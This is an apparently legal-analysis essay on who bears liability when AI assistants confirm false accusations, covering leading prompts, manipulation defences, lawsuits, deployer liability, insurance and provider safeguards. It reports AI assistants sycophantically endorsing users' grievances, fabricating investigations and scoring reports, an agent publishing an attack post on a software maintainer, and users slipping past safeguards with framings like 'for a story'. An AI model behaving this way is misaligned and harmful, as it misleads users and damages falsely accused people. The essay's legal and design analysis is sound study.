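The user's demand for agreement matters more to what the reader could reasonably believe. Someone who orders a machine to agree has less reason to treat its agreement as a finding. If the assistant answers only "You're right", a court might treat the reply as politeness. If it answers "You're right, I found several complaints", it has added a factual claim that the user didn't ask for, and the demand does little to explain that claim.

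A user who keeps asking can also get a false answer from a fairly reliable assistant. If the assistant wrongly confirms the accusation 15 per cent of the time, a user who asks in five separate chats has a 56 per cent chance (1 − 0.85⁵) of getting at least one "yes". A user who first gets it on the fifth attempt has already read four replies that didn't confirm the accusation, and so, like Riehl, the editor in *Walters*, has several reasons to doubt the answer. If they post only the fifth reply, other people won't know about the first four, and the user is much more at fault than the provider.

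Repeated attempts within one conversation are different, because the model calculates each reply from everything earlier in that conversation. A provider whose assistant corrects the user once and then endorses the accusation at the second complaint has a weaker defense than one whose assistant resists for an hour. Although the user insisted in both conversations, only the longer resistance shows that the safeguard had much effect.

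### The manipulation defence

Providers have accused users of misusing their products in several kinds of cases. Google complained that Robby Starbuck misused its tools, and OpenAI argued in the *New York Times*'s copyright suit that the newspaper had paid someone to exploit a bug in its products. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that a federal judge still let important parts of that suit continue in April 2025.

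The defence is convincing when the user manipulated the assistant. Suppose a former employee with a grudge disguises a request to get past the assistant's safeguards, or gives it invented evidence about Halden, and the assistant then accuses Halden of theft. The employee isn't deceived, because they know how they got the answer, and Halden loses nothing unless someone else sees it. If the employee shows it to customers, they have deliberately used the assistant to make a false accusation look independent, and a court would have good reason to treat them as mainly responsible.

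Providers can foresee at least some manipulation, since they test their models against it before release. It is therefore more useful to ask whether their safeguards were reasonable. No company can stop every determined user, and the law doesn't expect it to. A safeguard may have been adequate even if an elaborate deception defeated it, but probably not if adding "for a story" was enough to get around it.

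Providers sometimes describe fairly normal behaviour as manipulation. OpenAI did this with Riehl, who had mainly pasted in a web address and asked for a summary. A sensible test would be whether an honest person who believed the accusation, or wondered about it, might have typed the same thing. Such a person could easily type "They take deposits and vanish, don't they?" but would have no reason to plant false documents.

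A court needs to know what the user wrote to apply any such test. Google objected that Starbuck's complaint didn't disclose the prompts, according to Particle's *Google Moves to Dismiss Robby Starbuck Defamation Suit Over AI Outputs*. The objection is fair when the accused party, or someone working for them, typed the prompts. In most other cases, the accused party has never seen the conversation, and the provider may still have a record of it. A provider that blames the user should then have to produce that record.

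The judge in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* refused to assume, at an early stage of the case, that manipulative prompts explained Gemini's supposed admissions of bias. Her refusal concerned only those admissions, so Google can still try to prove that someone induced the 22 statements over which Starbuck is suing.

### A request to write the accusation

The instruction "Write a damning review of Halden Roofing, about how it takes deposits and vanishes" most resembles NewsGuard's malicious prompts, which produced by far the most falsehoods. But the instruction is not manipulation, since a homeowner who really had lost a deposit would write the same thing. She might want help because she is angry or doesn't write well.

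This also makes the provider's failure to refuse less clearly careless than the audit results suggest. The claims NewsGuard tested were provably false, and an assistant with good sources could discover that. But it has no obvious way to discover whether this user paid Halden a deposit, which the user does know. The request for a damning review is therefore the prompt that most justifies putting responsibility for the central accusation on the user.

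A provider can foresee that the user will publish the review, so the user's decision to post it probably wouldn't break the chain of causation if the provider was careless. The provider might have been careless if Halden had already sent it proof that the accusation was false, or if the assistant invented a date and a sum of money to make the story more vivid. A user who asks for a damning review hasn't asked for invented evidence, though a user who posts the review without reading it is careless too.

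### Sharing responsibility

Sometimes both the provider and the user are at fault. When an injured user sues a manufacturer, a court can often reduce the damages if the user misused the product. The provider can't use that rule against Halden, which didn't write the prompt and did nothing wrong. The provider can only argue that someone else should pay part of the damages.

How much Halden can collect from the provider depends on the state. Suppose a jury awards Halden the $9,000 it could most safely claim for two lost customers, and finds the provider 70 per cent responsible and a user who posted the reply 30 per cent. In a state where each wrongdoer is liable for the whole loss, Halden can collect all $9,000 from the provider, which may then try to recover $2,700 from the user. In a state where each pays only its own share, Halden gets $6,300 from the provider and has to pursue the user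 for the rest. Halden may not be able to identify the user, and even if it can, recovering $2,700 may not be worth the legal fees.

A court can assign a share of fault only to someone who has done something wrong. A homeowner who asks a question in a private chat, however leading, has told no other person that Halden is dishonest. She has probably not wronged Halden, so the provider would have nobody to share its liability with.

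### When ChatGPT allegedly agreed with a grievance

Two suits filed in 2026 concern users who already had a grievance when they turned to ChatGPT. Neither plaintiff sued for defamation, but in both cases a court may have to decide how far OpenAI is responsible for what a user did after ChatGPT agreed with them.

Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March. According to Nippon Life (2026), Graciela Dela Torre had settled a claim against the company over disability benefits in January 2024. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her that she couldn't. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. ChatGPT allegedly concluded that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write a motion to reopen the case, and then dozens of other court documents.

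The accusation in that first reply was against the lawyer, not Nippon Life. He might have only a weak defamation claim, since Dela Torre had his letter and "gaslighting" is largely a judgement about it. A later document is closer to the Halden problem. In April 2025, Dela Torre asked the court to accept as fact that regulators had made several findings against Nippon Life, including that it had failed to pay benefits on a million policies. Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT helped write this request and that the findings are false. Some of them supposedly came from Japanese regulators, which have no authority over the American company, so someone may have confused it with its Japanese parent. It is unclear whether Dela Torre or ChatGPT introduced these findings.

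Statements in court documents are usually privileged, which may be one reason Nippon Life chose claims other than defamation. It accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement, helping her misuse court procedure, and practising law without a licence. To win the settlement claim, Nippon Life has to show that OpenAI knew about the agreement and intentionally induced her to break it.

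OpenAI puts the responsibility on the user. According to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI's position is that the insurer should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes OpenAI as arguing in its filing that whether Dela Torre made appropriate arguments "is a question of her actions". OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT only predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent that the claims require.

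Nippon Life replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for its tool. It also argues that OpenAI showed its intent through the way it trained the model, and knew about the conversations because it monitors them (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*). This argument seems weak, because training an assistant to be helpful, or even too agreeable, is very different from intending that a particular woman break her contract. The case was still pending in October 2026.

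The dates also create a problem for Nippon Life. Dela Torre told her lawyer on 3 January 2025 that she wanted to challenge the settlement. By Nippon Life's own account, she began using ChatGPT for legal help around 7 January, after he had refused, so ChatGPT didn't give her the idea. It may have removed the main obstacle, a lawyer whose advice she still followed, and it clearly made it easier for her to produce so many documents. A company accused by a user with a long-standing grievance would also face the question of what the assistant's agreement added.

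The other plaintiff is a woman suing as Jane Doe in a California state court. *Complaint* (Moghaddas, 2026), written by her lawyer, alleges that her former boyfriend used GPT-4o to analyse their breakup and that it repeatedly took his side. It then allegedly generated dozens of reports styled as psychological assessments. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96 per cent and her 26 per cent. He sent such material to her family, friends and business contacts. Doe has not seen the conversations, so these allegations rest on the reports, his emails and his behaviour.

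If the allegations are correct, the boyfriend gave ChatGPT a one-sided account, and its reports not only agreed with him but added scores, diagnoses and the appearance of an expert method. In one email, he wrote that ChatGPT used to disagree with him about his health but had changed after "thousands of hours of consistent, reproducible input". This claim is not reliable evidence of how the model worked. If the conversation records support it, however, they would show an extremely insistent user gradually getting the answers he wanted. OpenAI might call that manipulation, but he appears to have believed the answers, unlike someone who tricks an assistant to harm a rival.

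Doe's claims include negligence and defective design. American law doesn't usually require a company to protect people from someone else's crimes, so she has to explain why OpenAI owed her a duty. She argues, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, that OpenAI itself put her in danger. It suspended the man's account in August 2025 over content about weapons capable of mass casualties, then restored it a day later. In November she told OpenAI that he was stalking her and using ChatGPT to produce false reports about her. OpenAI called her message "extremely serious and troubling" but, she alleges, did nothing more. The man was arrested in January 2026.

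These facts make his conduct much easier to foresee than the conduct of an anonymous user who asks a leading question. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibited defamation, harassment and scoring people on their social behaviour. The policies help OpenAI show that the user broke its rules, but they also show that OpenAI expected some users to try to break them.

On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The emergency order didn't decide whether OpenAI was liable, and no later ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. Doe may find some support in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over a teenager's suicide. The federal judge in that case found it plausible that the companies owed a duty of care because of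 the foreseeable risks of humanlike chatbots, according to Quinn Emanuel.

These other claims would help Halden less. Unlike Doe, who feared for her life, Halden has only lost money, and American courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses in ordinary negligence cases. A claim that the provider interfered with Halden's contracts would require intent, which is harder to prove than carelessness.

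Courts also try to stop plaintiffs from using other claims to avoid the limits on defamation claims. Jerry Falwell lost his libel claim over a parody advertisement in *Hustler*, but the jury awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned that award in 1988 and held that a public figure must prove actual malice for that claim too. A court could apply similar reasoning to a well-known company that recasts its complaint about an assistant's false "yes" as a product defect claim.

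## Liability of users and of businesses that deploy an assistant

A user who types a false accusation into a private chat usually hasn't defamed anyone, because no other person has read it. Showing the reply to someone else can make the user liable, and the assistant's agreement is a weak excuse. A business that puts an assistant on its own website will also struggle to avoid liability by blaming the software, judging by Canadian and German decisions about other kinds of false statements.

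### Typing the accusation

Publication requires a human reader, so sending "Halden Roofing takes people's deposits and vanishes" to a language model is not publication in itself. The closest precedents concern messages that someone has to handle on the way. In *Williamson v Freer* (1874), an English court held that sending a libel by telegram published it to the telegraph clerks, but nobody has to handle a message sent to a language model.

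Providers' staff read some conversations, for example to investigate abuse. If an employee reads the accusation against Halden, a third party has received it, and the user could have expected this if the provider's terms mentioned such reviews. But Halden would first have to discover that someone had read the conversation, and the reviewer is unlikely to be looking for a roofer. An English court would probably end the claim, as in *Jameel*, because so little was at stake.

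The user faces a bigger risk if other people read the conversation. An employer may be able to see what staff type into a company account. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by link began to appear in Google's search results, and OpenAI withdrew the option that made them searchable. The Restatement treats negligent communication as publication, so a user who carelessly made such a chat public might count as a publisher.

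### Posting, forwarding and printing the reply

A user who posts a screenshot of an assistant answering "Yes, they do" to an accusation publishes that accusation to everyone who reads the post. Under the republication rule, the user can be liable even though the assistant composed the words. In the United States, Section 230 may protect a user who reposts a story that the assistant supplied, but probably not a user who supplied the accusation.

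A user's liability can depend as much on who receives the accusation as on what it says. American and English law protect some honest warnings between people with a shared interest, so a homeowner who forwards the assistant's reply to a neighbour about to pay Halden a deposit may have a defence. She could lose that defence by posting the reply on a public page. A rival roofer who sends it to Halden's customers would find the defence much harder to claim, and Halden might also sue for interference with its contracts.

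A newspaper that prints the claim about the attorney general can't rely on the fair report privilege, because there is no investigation to report.

### Whether "the assistant confirmed it" shows care

Because Halden is a private firm, it would normally have to show that the user was negligent. The user could answer that she checked with an assistant before posting. In The Daily Record's *Courts test new frontier of defamation law as AI enters the mix*, the media lawyer Bernie Rhodes compares this to relying on a news agency. News outlets may republish a report from a reputable agency if they have no reason to doubt it. Rhodes thinks it is unclear whether users can rely on AI tools the same way, given the tools' reputation for mistakes.

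AEI goes further, arguing that journalists who depend on such tools act both negligently and recklessly. OpenAI's terms support the negligence claim, because they tell users to evaluate output for accuracy and not to treat it as "a sole source of truth". But recklessness requires serious doubts about the statement, so a homeowner who simply believed the "yes" was probably not reckless, however careless she was. Riehl, the editor in *Walters*, had already caught ChatGPT inventing things and would have been at much greater risk of liability if he had printed its story.

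*One year on* (Tedone, 2026) discusses the "reasonable user" whose perspective the Georgia judge adopted in *Walters*. If such a user would check ChatGPT's output before believing it, someone who posts it unchecked has fallen short of that standard, so the reasoning that helped OpenAI would count against the user. The judge in *Keene* thought ordinary searchers might well take an AI Overview as fact, which favors the user. Even so, a person can reasonably believe a statement and still be careless in repeating it to thousands of people.

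A leading prompt further weakens the user's excuse. Someone who asked "They take deposits and vanish, don't they?" suggested the answer herself. She could have asked a neutral question, opened any linked pages or called the attorney general's office. One call would have shown that the investigation was invented.

### People who have faced consequences

*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) counts nine claims over allegedly defamatory AI output filed in American courts by June 2026. The best-known target AI companies. Marc Fuller, a Texas lawyer writing for the Dallas Bar Association (2026), expects that future plaintiffs may instead sue the person who wrote the prompts or repeated the output. He adds that investigating fault is expensive, so even a user who wins could face a large bill. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) presents a case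 involving a University of Tennessee coach as a test of the law on AI-generated content.

In March 2026, a Beijing court ruled against a user who had used AI to make videos about a livestreaming host who had died. According to China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026), the videos falsely claimed that the host relied on pills and alcohol to work and was under pressure to stream for 15 hours a day. The host's agency sued over the damage to its own reputation and won an apology and compensation. The court held that users must verify AI-generated content before they publish it, and criticised the defendant for not labelling the videos or citing sources. MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026) reports that the court also rejected AI authorship as a defence.

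Chinese authorities can punish users without a libel suit. Two people received administrative detention and fines for AI-made videos of car accidents that defamed the manufacturer Xiaomi, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Videos Lead to Legal Action Against Xiaomi Defamers* (2026). Neither Chinese case involved an assistant that misled its user by agreeing with them. The verification duty the Beijing court imposed would also cover a screenshot of an assistant's answer, but an American public figure would have to prove much more than a failure to check.

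An Australian incident from 2023 comes closer to the Halden problem, though it never reached a court. Accounting academics used Google's Bard while preparing a submission to a parliamentary inquiry into consulting firms. The submission repeated Bard's false accusations, including a claim that KPMG had been complicit in a wage scandal at 7-Eleven. The academics apologised after the firms complained. Parliamentary privilege protects such submissions from defamation suits, but it would not have protected a newspaper article making the same claims.

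### Replies in public threads

When a user tags Grok in a thread on X, everyone can read both the prompt and the reply, so the prompt is itself a publication. A genuine question usually isn't defamatory. In *Chapin v. Knight-Ridder* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a question can defame only if readers would reasonably take it as asserting a false fact. Under that test, "Is Halden Roofing reliable?" is safe, while "They take deposits and vanish, don't they?" is closer to an assertion.

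The user might also be liable for Grok's answer, since people who start a libel can be liable for repetition they should have expected. A user who puts an accusation to Grok where thousands of people can read it should expect that Grok may agree, but probably couldn't be expected to foresee that it would invent eleven homeowners.

The provider can still be liable even if a user or deploying business is too. The Hamburg court held xAI responsible for Grok's false claim about Campact, and OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) emphasises that the claim was publicly accessible. Plaintiffs will often prefer to sue the provider, which is easier to find than an anonymous user. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* describes a class action that was filed against xAI in January 2026 over images Grok allegedly generated and that includes a defamation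 claim.

### Agents that send email or post

Some assistants, usually called agents, can send messages and publish posts without the user approving each one. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, not as an agent in the legal sense. So if a homeowner's assistant emails her neighbours that Halden is a fraud, a court would probably treat the email as hers, even if she never read it.

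Whether she was at fault depends on her instructions. If she approved the draft, she is in the same position as if she had typed it. If she wrote "Warn the neighbours about Halden" and the assistant added a claim about an investigation, she was probably careless to let an accusation go out unread. If she asked it only to compare three roofers and decline two of the quotes, but it told a referral website that Halden steals deposits, she had little reason to expect any accusation, and the provider's design choices become much more important. Joseph Meadows, a defamation lawyer, suggested to The Daily Record that courts may look to the developers' state of mind when an AI acts fairly autonomously.

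Benjamin Siders, another lawyer in the same article, compares AI companies to people who keep wild animals. The owner of an escaped tiger is liable no matter how carefully he built the cage. American libel law can't go that far, at least on matters of public concern, because *Gertz* rules out liability without fault.

The accused party may also be unable to find the user. In February 2026, an AI agent published a blog post attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, after he rejected code it had submitted. The post did not identify the person running the agent. Much of it was opinion about Shambaugh's motives, which would have made a libel claim difficult anyway.

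### Businesses that answer for their chatbots

The best-known decision about a deployer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he used the airline's website chatbot while looking for flights to the funeral. It told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The chatbot linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which did not allow bereavement discount applications for completed travel, and the airline refused to pay him the discount.

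Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website (quoted in Low, 2024, *Re*). It also saw no reason for the customer, Moffatt, to check one part of the website against another. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline negligent and awarded $650.88 in damages.

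The award in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* went to a customer who had relied on false information about the airline's own fares. A home-repair website is expected to know its own prices, but not the history of every roofer. The precedent is also not strong. The law professor Steve Hedley, introducing it to a mailing list of private lawyers (Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially.

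A higher court in Germany has since reached a similar result. Aesthetify GmbH offers cosmetic treatments, and its managing directors appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". According to *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026), the company's chatbot told users that the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title they did not hold. A consumer association sued under competition law, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop.

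Aesthetify could not treat its chatbot as a third party, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* says the court attributed the chatbot's replies to the business as its own conduct. That reasoning seems to cover a chatbot that falsely accuses someone else as well as one that falsely praises its owner. But the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and the ruling was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

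Courts don't attribute everything a chatbot writes to the company behind it. Gowling WLG's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* describes a Chinese chatbot that gave a wrong answer, insisted on it and promised the user ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. The user sued the company that developed and operated the chatbot. In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court applied a fault-based test and dismissed the claim, and it did not treat the promise as the company's own. The ruling may help a company whose assistant makes an absurd offer, but it is less relevant to a false statement that damages an outsider, who never had a chance to judge how reliable the assistant was.

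### Dividing responsibility between deployer and provider

If a home-repair website's chatbot falsely calls Halden a fraud, both the website's owner and the company that built the model may be publishers. Halden can sue both, but it has to prove fault separately against each. Which claim is stronger will often depend on what caused the reply.

| Cause of the false reply | Stronger claim |
|---|---|
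| The model often invents investigations into small firms, whoever deploys it | Against the provider |
| The website told the chatbot to agree with customers and keep them happy | Against the deployer |
| The website supplied unverified reviews as the chatbot's only source | Against the deployer |
| The provider made the model more agreeable without telling the website | Against the provider |
| Halden sent proof to the website alone, and the website ignored it | Against the deployer |

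The website might argue that, like a bookseller, it only passed on another company's text and is liable only if it had reason to know about the accusation. Fuller notes that some scholars, including Lidsky, think language models may resemble distributors more than traditional publishers. The website could also claim that the model provider is "another" information content provider under Section 230. Both arguments are weaker if the website wrote the instructions that produced the reply, because it helped create that reply.

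A deployer has more responsibility when it downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, because the developer may never see the conversations and can't correct that copy. Halden would have to complain to the deployer, which can correct it.

### What terms of use and indemnities can do

Terms of use are a contract between the provider and its users, so they don't bind an outsider whom one of them defames. According to Ballard Spahr (2024), OpenAI argued in *Walters* that it should not be liable because its terms warned users about errors. The warnings later helped OpenAI win, but the terms could not take away Walters's right to sue.

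A contract can decide who bears the cost of a claim. It may include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses, from either the AI provider or the business that deploys the assistant. OpenAI's late-2024 terms required businesses, but not individual consumers, to indemnify it against certain claims by others. Bloomberg Government reports that large customers demand indemnities from AI companies for defamation claims. The indemnities providers advertise have mostly covered copyright, so a deployer's contract may not cover libel.

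Small deployers often have to accept the provider's standard terms, which commonly cap what the provider must pay. Suppose the home-repair website pays $200 a month for a model, and the contract caps the provider's liability at a year's fees. Halden wins $9,000 from the website, which has also spent $60,000 on lawyers. Even if the provider was entirely to blame, the website can recover at most $2,400 of the $69,000 it lost under the contract.

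An indemnity doesn't reduce what Halden can claim, and it is worthless if the company that gave it can't pay. Courts may also refuse to enforce one that covers deliberate wrongdoing. A provider that knew an accusation was false and kept publishing it might therefore have to bear the loss itself.

### *Battle v. Microsoft*

An arbitration clause can keep an accused party out of court if that party is a customer. Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator in Maryland, found that Microsoft's Bing search engine had confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Lambert quotes Bing's false statement that he had been sentenced to eighteen years after pleading guilty to seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States.

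Battle sued Microsoft for $25 million on 7 July 2023, without a lawyer. His seven claims included libel, negligence, product liability and assault. He also complained about Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, and later asked for an injunction. In June 2024, Microsoft asked the court to send the dispute to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a judge or jury.

Microsoft relied on an account that Battle had opened in December 2003. According to *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (US District Court for the District of Maryland, 2024), account holders had to click "Next" to accept updated terms before they could continue. Microsoft presented evidence that Battle last did so on 12 October 2023, three months after filing his suit. The August 2022 terms already contained essentially the same clause. The clause defined a dispute "as broad as it can be", covering any claim about Microsoft's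 services under any legal theory except certain intellectual property disputes.

Battle objected that Microsoft had introduced new arbitration agreements after he sued, that his assault claim fell outside the clause, and that Microsoft had given up its right to arbitrate during earlier talks. Judge Lydia Kay Griggsby rejected all three objections on 23 October 2024. She put the case on hold and denied his request for an injunction as moot. She did not decide whether Bing's output was defamatory. A year later, Lambert found nothing on the docket showing that the arbitration had finished.

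Griggsby reasoned that the claims arose from Battle's use of Bing and Copilot. This is questionable for the libel claim, because the damage came from what other people might read about him and could have happened if he had never opened an account. But the clause covers any claim "concerning the Services", which is wide enough to include the libel claim. Battle didn't respond to the substance of Microsoft's arguments, so the case is weak evidence of how a court would rule if a lawyer contested the point.

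Appeals courts disagree about how literally to read such clauses. In two 2020 cases, customers had agreed to arbitration when they bought mobile service from AT&T, and later sued the television company DIRECTV over unwanted calls. The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, held in *Mey* that the clause covered the dispute. The Ninth Circuit refused to order arbitration in *Revitch*, a similar case, because the customer could not have expected the contract to cover such a dispute. An accused party who sues a company for libel could make much the same argument if the arbitration clause came from an old email account with that company.

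Halden should therefore expect a provider to check whether the firm has an account. If only the owner has a personal account, the firm can argue that it never agreed to the provider's terms. Arbitration would also affect the remedy. Microsoft's clause barred the arbitrator from granting relief that would affect non-parties. Microsoft could argue that this rules out an order changing what other users see, which may be what an accused party needs most.

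### Insurance

Many American businesses are insured against libel claims without knowing it, because a standard general liability policy covers libel under "personal and advertising injury". In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injury, property damage and libel claims that arise from generative AI. Another applies only to the part of the policy that covers libel. Insurers choose whether to add these exclusions, so a business has to read its own policy to find out whether it has one. In July, Claims Journal ran a headline about growing interest in AI exclusions.

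Losing cover would hurt the home-repair website even if it won, because general liability insurers normally pay for the defence as well as any damages. In the example above, the lawyers cost far more than the $9,000 award. The loss of cover also matters to Halden, since an uninsured website may not be able to pay. The large AI providers are less affected, because standard policies already exclude many libel claims against publishers and internet companies, so these providers need specialist media or technology cover. Bloomberg Government advises AI companies to check whether their policies match the risks they accept in contracts.

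It isn't always clear whether a claim arises from generative AI. If an assistant invented the investigation into Halden, the exclusion probably applies. If an employee wrote the accusation and used the assistant only to correct the spelling, the business could argue that the libel came from the employee. American courts usually interpret unclear exclusions against the insurer, so the business might keep its cover. But it would have to show that its own employee made the accusation, which Halden would also want to prove.

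## What providers can do to prevent and correct false endorsements

A provider can change how it trains its assistant, check replies before users see them, and block particular accusations after someone complains. Each measure lets some false accusations through and stops some true ones. For example, an extremely cautious assistant would also protect a roofer who really had stolen a customer's deposit. American negligence law requires only precautions whose benefits outweigh their burdens. Some proposals would make a provider pay for a false accusation even if the provider had taken every reasonable precaution.

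### Training an assistant to disagree

In 2023, researchers at Google tried to reduce sycophancy by training models on statements known to be true or false. They paired the statements with invented users who agreed or disagreed at random, and trained the models to give the correct answer either way. The models then followed users' opinions less often. But the method requires a model that can already judge the statements, so the researchers left out those that a model couldn't judge correctly without the user's opinion. A model that has learned nothing about Halden Roofing can't judge an accusation against the company, so the developer would have to train it to say that it has no evidence.

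Kalai and colleagues partly blame hallucination on tests that reward guessing, and suggest deducting points for wrong answers. For example, a model could be instructed to answer only if it is more than 90 per cent sure, with one point for a correct answer and nine deducted for a wrong one. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right would then lose eight points on average (0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 9), while "I don't know" would lose nothing.

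Training can also make an assistant more agreeable. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. It explained that the update had used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025) cites the episode as an example of a model breaking its company's published rules, because OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy.

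Providers also have a commercial reason to tolerate some sycophancy. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* quotes a 2026 study in *Science* in which participants found sycophantic replies more trustworthy and were more likely to return to the assistant that gave them. An accused party would therefore want to know whether the provider had tested a less agreeable version and rejected it because users liked it less.

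### Checking an accusation before affirming it

The Munich court thought that Google could have compared its AI Overview with the pages behind it. For a question about Halden's deposits, a check of this kind might work as follows:

1. A second model reads the draft reply and picks out any accusation against a named person or firm.
2. The software searches for pages about that accusation.
3. It checks whether each page concerns the same Halden Roofing, for example by comparing addresses or licence numbers.
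4. It checks whether the page actually makes the accusation, and whether the page is a court record, a news report or an anonymous review.
5. If nothing supports the accusation, the assistant rewrites the reply.

The third step would have prevented several of the errors that reached court. In the cases of the Munich publishers, the Aachen doctor and Jeffery Battle, the software had wrongly linked them to information about someone else.

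The rewritten reply can help the user without endorsing the accusation. The assistant could answer, "You say they take deposits and vanish, but I found no complaints or lawsuits about that. The state licensing board can tell you whether anyone has complained." This attributes the accusation to the user, adds no unsupported details and tells a homeowner who has good reason to worry where to check for complaints.

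Even without a search, an assistant can sometimes catch its own fabrication by checking its answer again. In *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Eugene Volokh describes asking ChatGPT for American law professors who had been convicted of crimes. It named a real professor and said the professor had faced allegations of plagiarism. When he asked for more about the allegations, it replied that there were none. Volokh suggests that an assistant could automatically recheck any reply that seems to accuse someone of misconduct.

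He also suggests that an assistant that often invents quotations could stop using quotation marks, which make a statement look real. A similar rule could allow the assistant to mention figures, dates and official investigations only if it has found them in a source. That rule would have kept the eleven homeowners and the attorney general out of the reply about Halden.

There is little direct evidence of how well these checks work on accusations against real firms. The closest is probably Alexa+'s result in NewsGuard's audit, but a small roofer rarely appears in the news, so access to good news sources would help less with accusations against one.

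### Blocking an accusation after a complaint

Volokh's best-known proposal is "notice-and-blocking", set out in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*. Once someone shows the provider that an accusation is false, an employee adds it to a list. Software compares each new reply with the list and removes any match before the user sees it, so the provider doesn't have to retrain the model.

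Recognising a match is difficult. A filter that looks for "Halden" near "deposit" would miss "they pocket your down payment" and might delete "Halden returned my deposit". A second language model could instead check whether a reply means that Halden keeps deposits without doing the work. Volokh expects some errors of both kinds, but he would require providers to take only reasonable steps. He isn't very concerned about users who deliberately evade the filter, because they will probably realise the result is unreliable.

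Complaints have had mixed results so far. According to Browning, Battle alleged that Microsoft removed the false results about him several times but that they reappeared under other web addresses. LG München I records that the Munich publishers sent Google a formal warning on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked them for more information.

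Robby Starbuck's dispute with Meta shows that an assistant can keep repeating an accusation after its provider has been told about it. On 5 August 2024, Starbuck learned that Meta's assistant had said he was at the Capitol riot. The same day, he tagged several Meta executives on X and asked for a retraction, an apology and measures to stop it from happening again. His lawyer also wrote to the company. A week later, according to his complaint as Browning summarises it, the assistant was also saying that he had filmed inside the Capitol.

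On 23 August, Meta's lawyer told Starbuck's lawyer that the company had taken appropriate action and considered the matter closed. Starbuck alleges that in December the assistant was still linking him to the riot, and that by April 2025 it had added claims that he had pleaded guilty and denied the Holocaust. He sued on 29 April. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, then apologised publicly and acknowledged that the company's earlier fix had not addressed the underlying problem.

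Meta and Starbuck settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise the company on political bias in its AI. Neither side disclosed whether Meta paid him. The settlement gave him some influence over how the company prevents such errors, but Meta seems unlikely to offer the same role to someone less prominent, such as a roofer.

### Filtering names

A cruder measure is to stop the assistant from writing a name at all. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with a few other names, including those of Jonathan Turley, the law professor it had falsely accused of harassment, and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it let ChatGPT write the name again.

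Hood had reported bribery at a company that prints banknotes, and ChatGPT had falsely described him as one of the people convicted over it. The filter on his name stopped the libel, but it also stopped users from learning that he was the whistleblower. Such a filter also affects everyone who shares the name, and someone could put a filtered name on a web page to prevent the assistant from summarising the page.

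Name filters work even less well for companies than for people. An assistant blocked from writing "Halden Roofing" couldn't accuse the firm by name, but it also couldn't recommend the firm or give out its phone number. A firm that depends on new customers might lose more business from this than from an assistant occasionally agreeing with a false accusation.

### What providers' policies say

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified "how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises". A leading prompt about Halden contains such a premise. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a further update on 29 October that covers memory and personalisation. This matters because models in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests agreed more often when they had a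 profile of the user.

thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" among the rules of the February 2025 version. Both were user-level rules, which meant that a user could ask the assistant to set them aside. Someone who writes "Tell me I'm right" is arguably doing that, though not on Halden's behalf.

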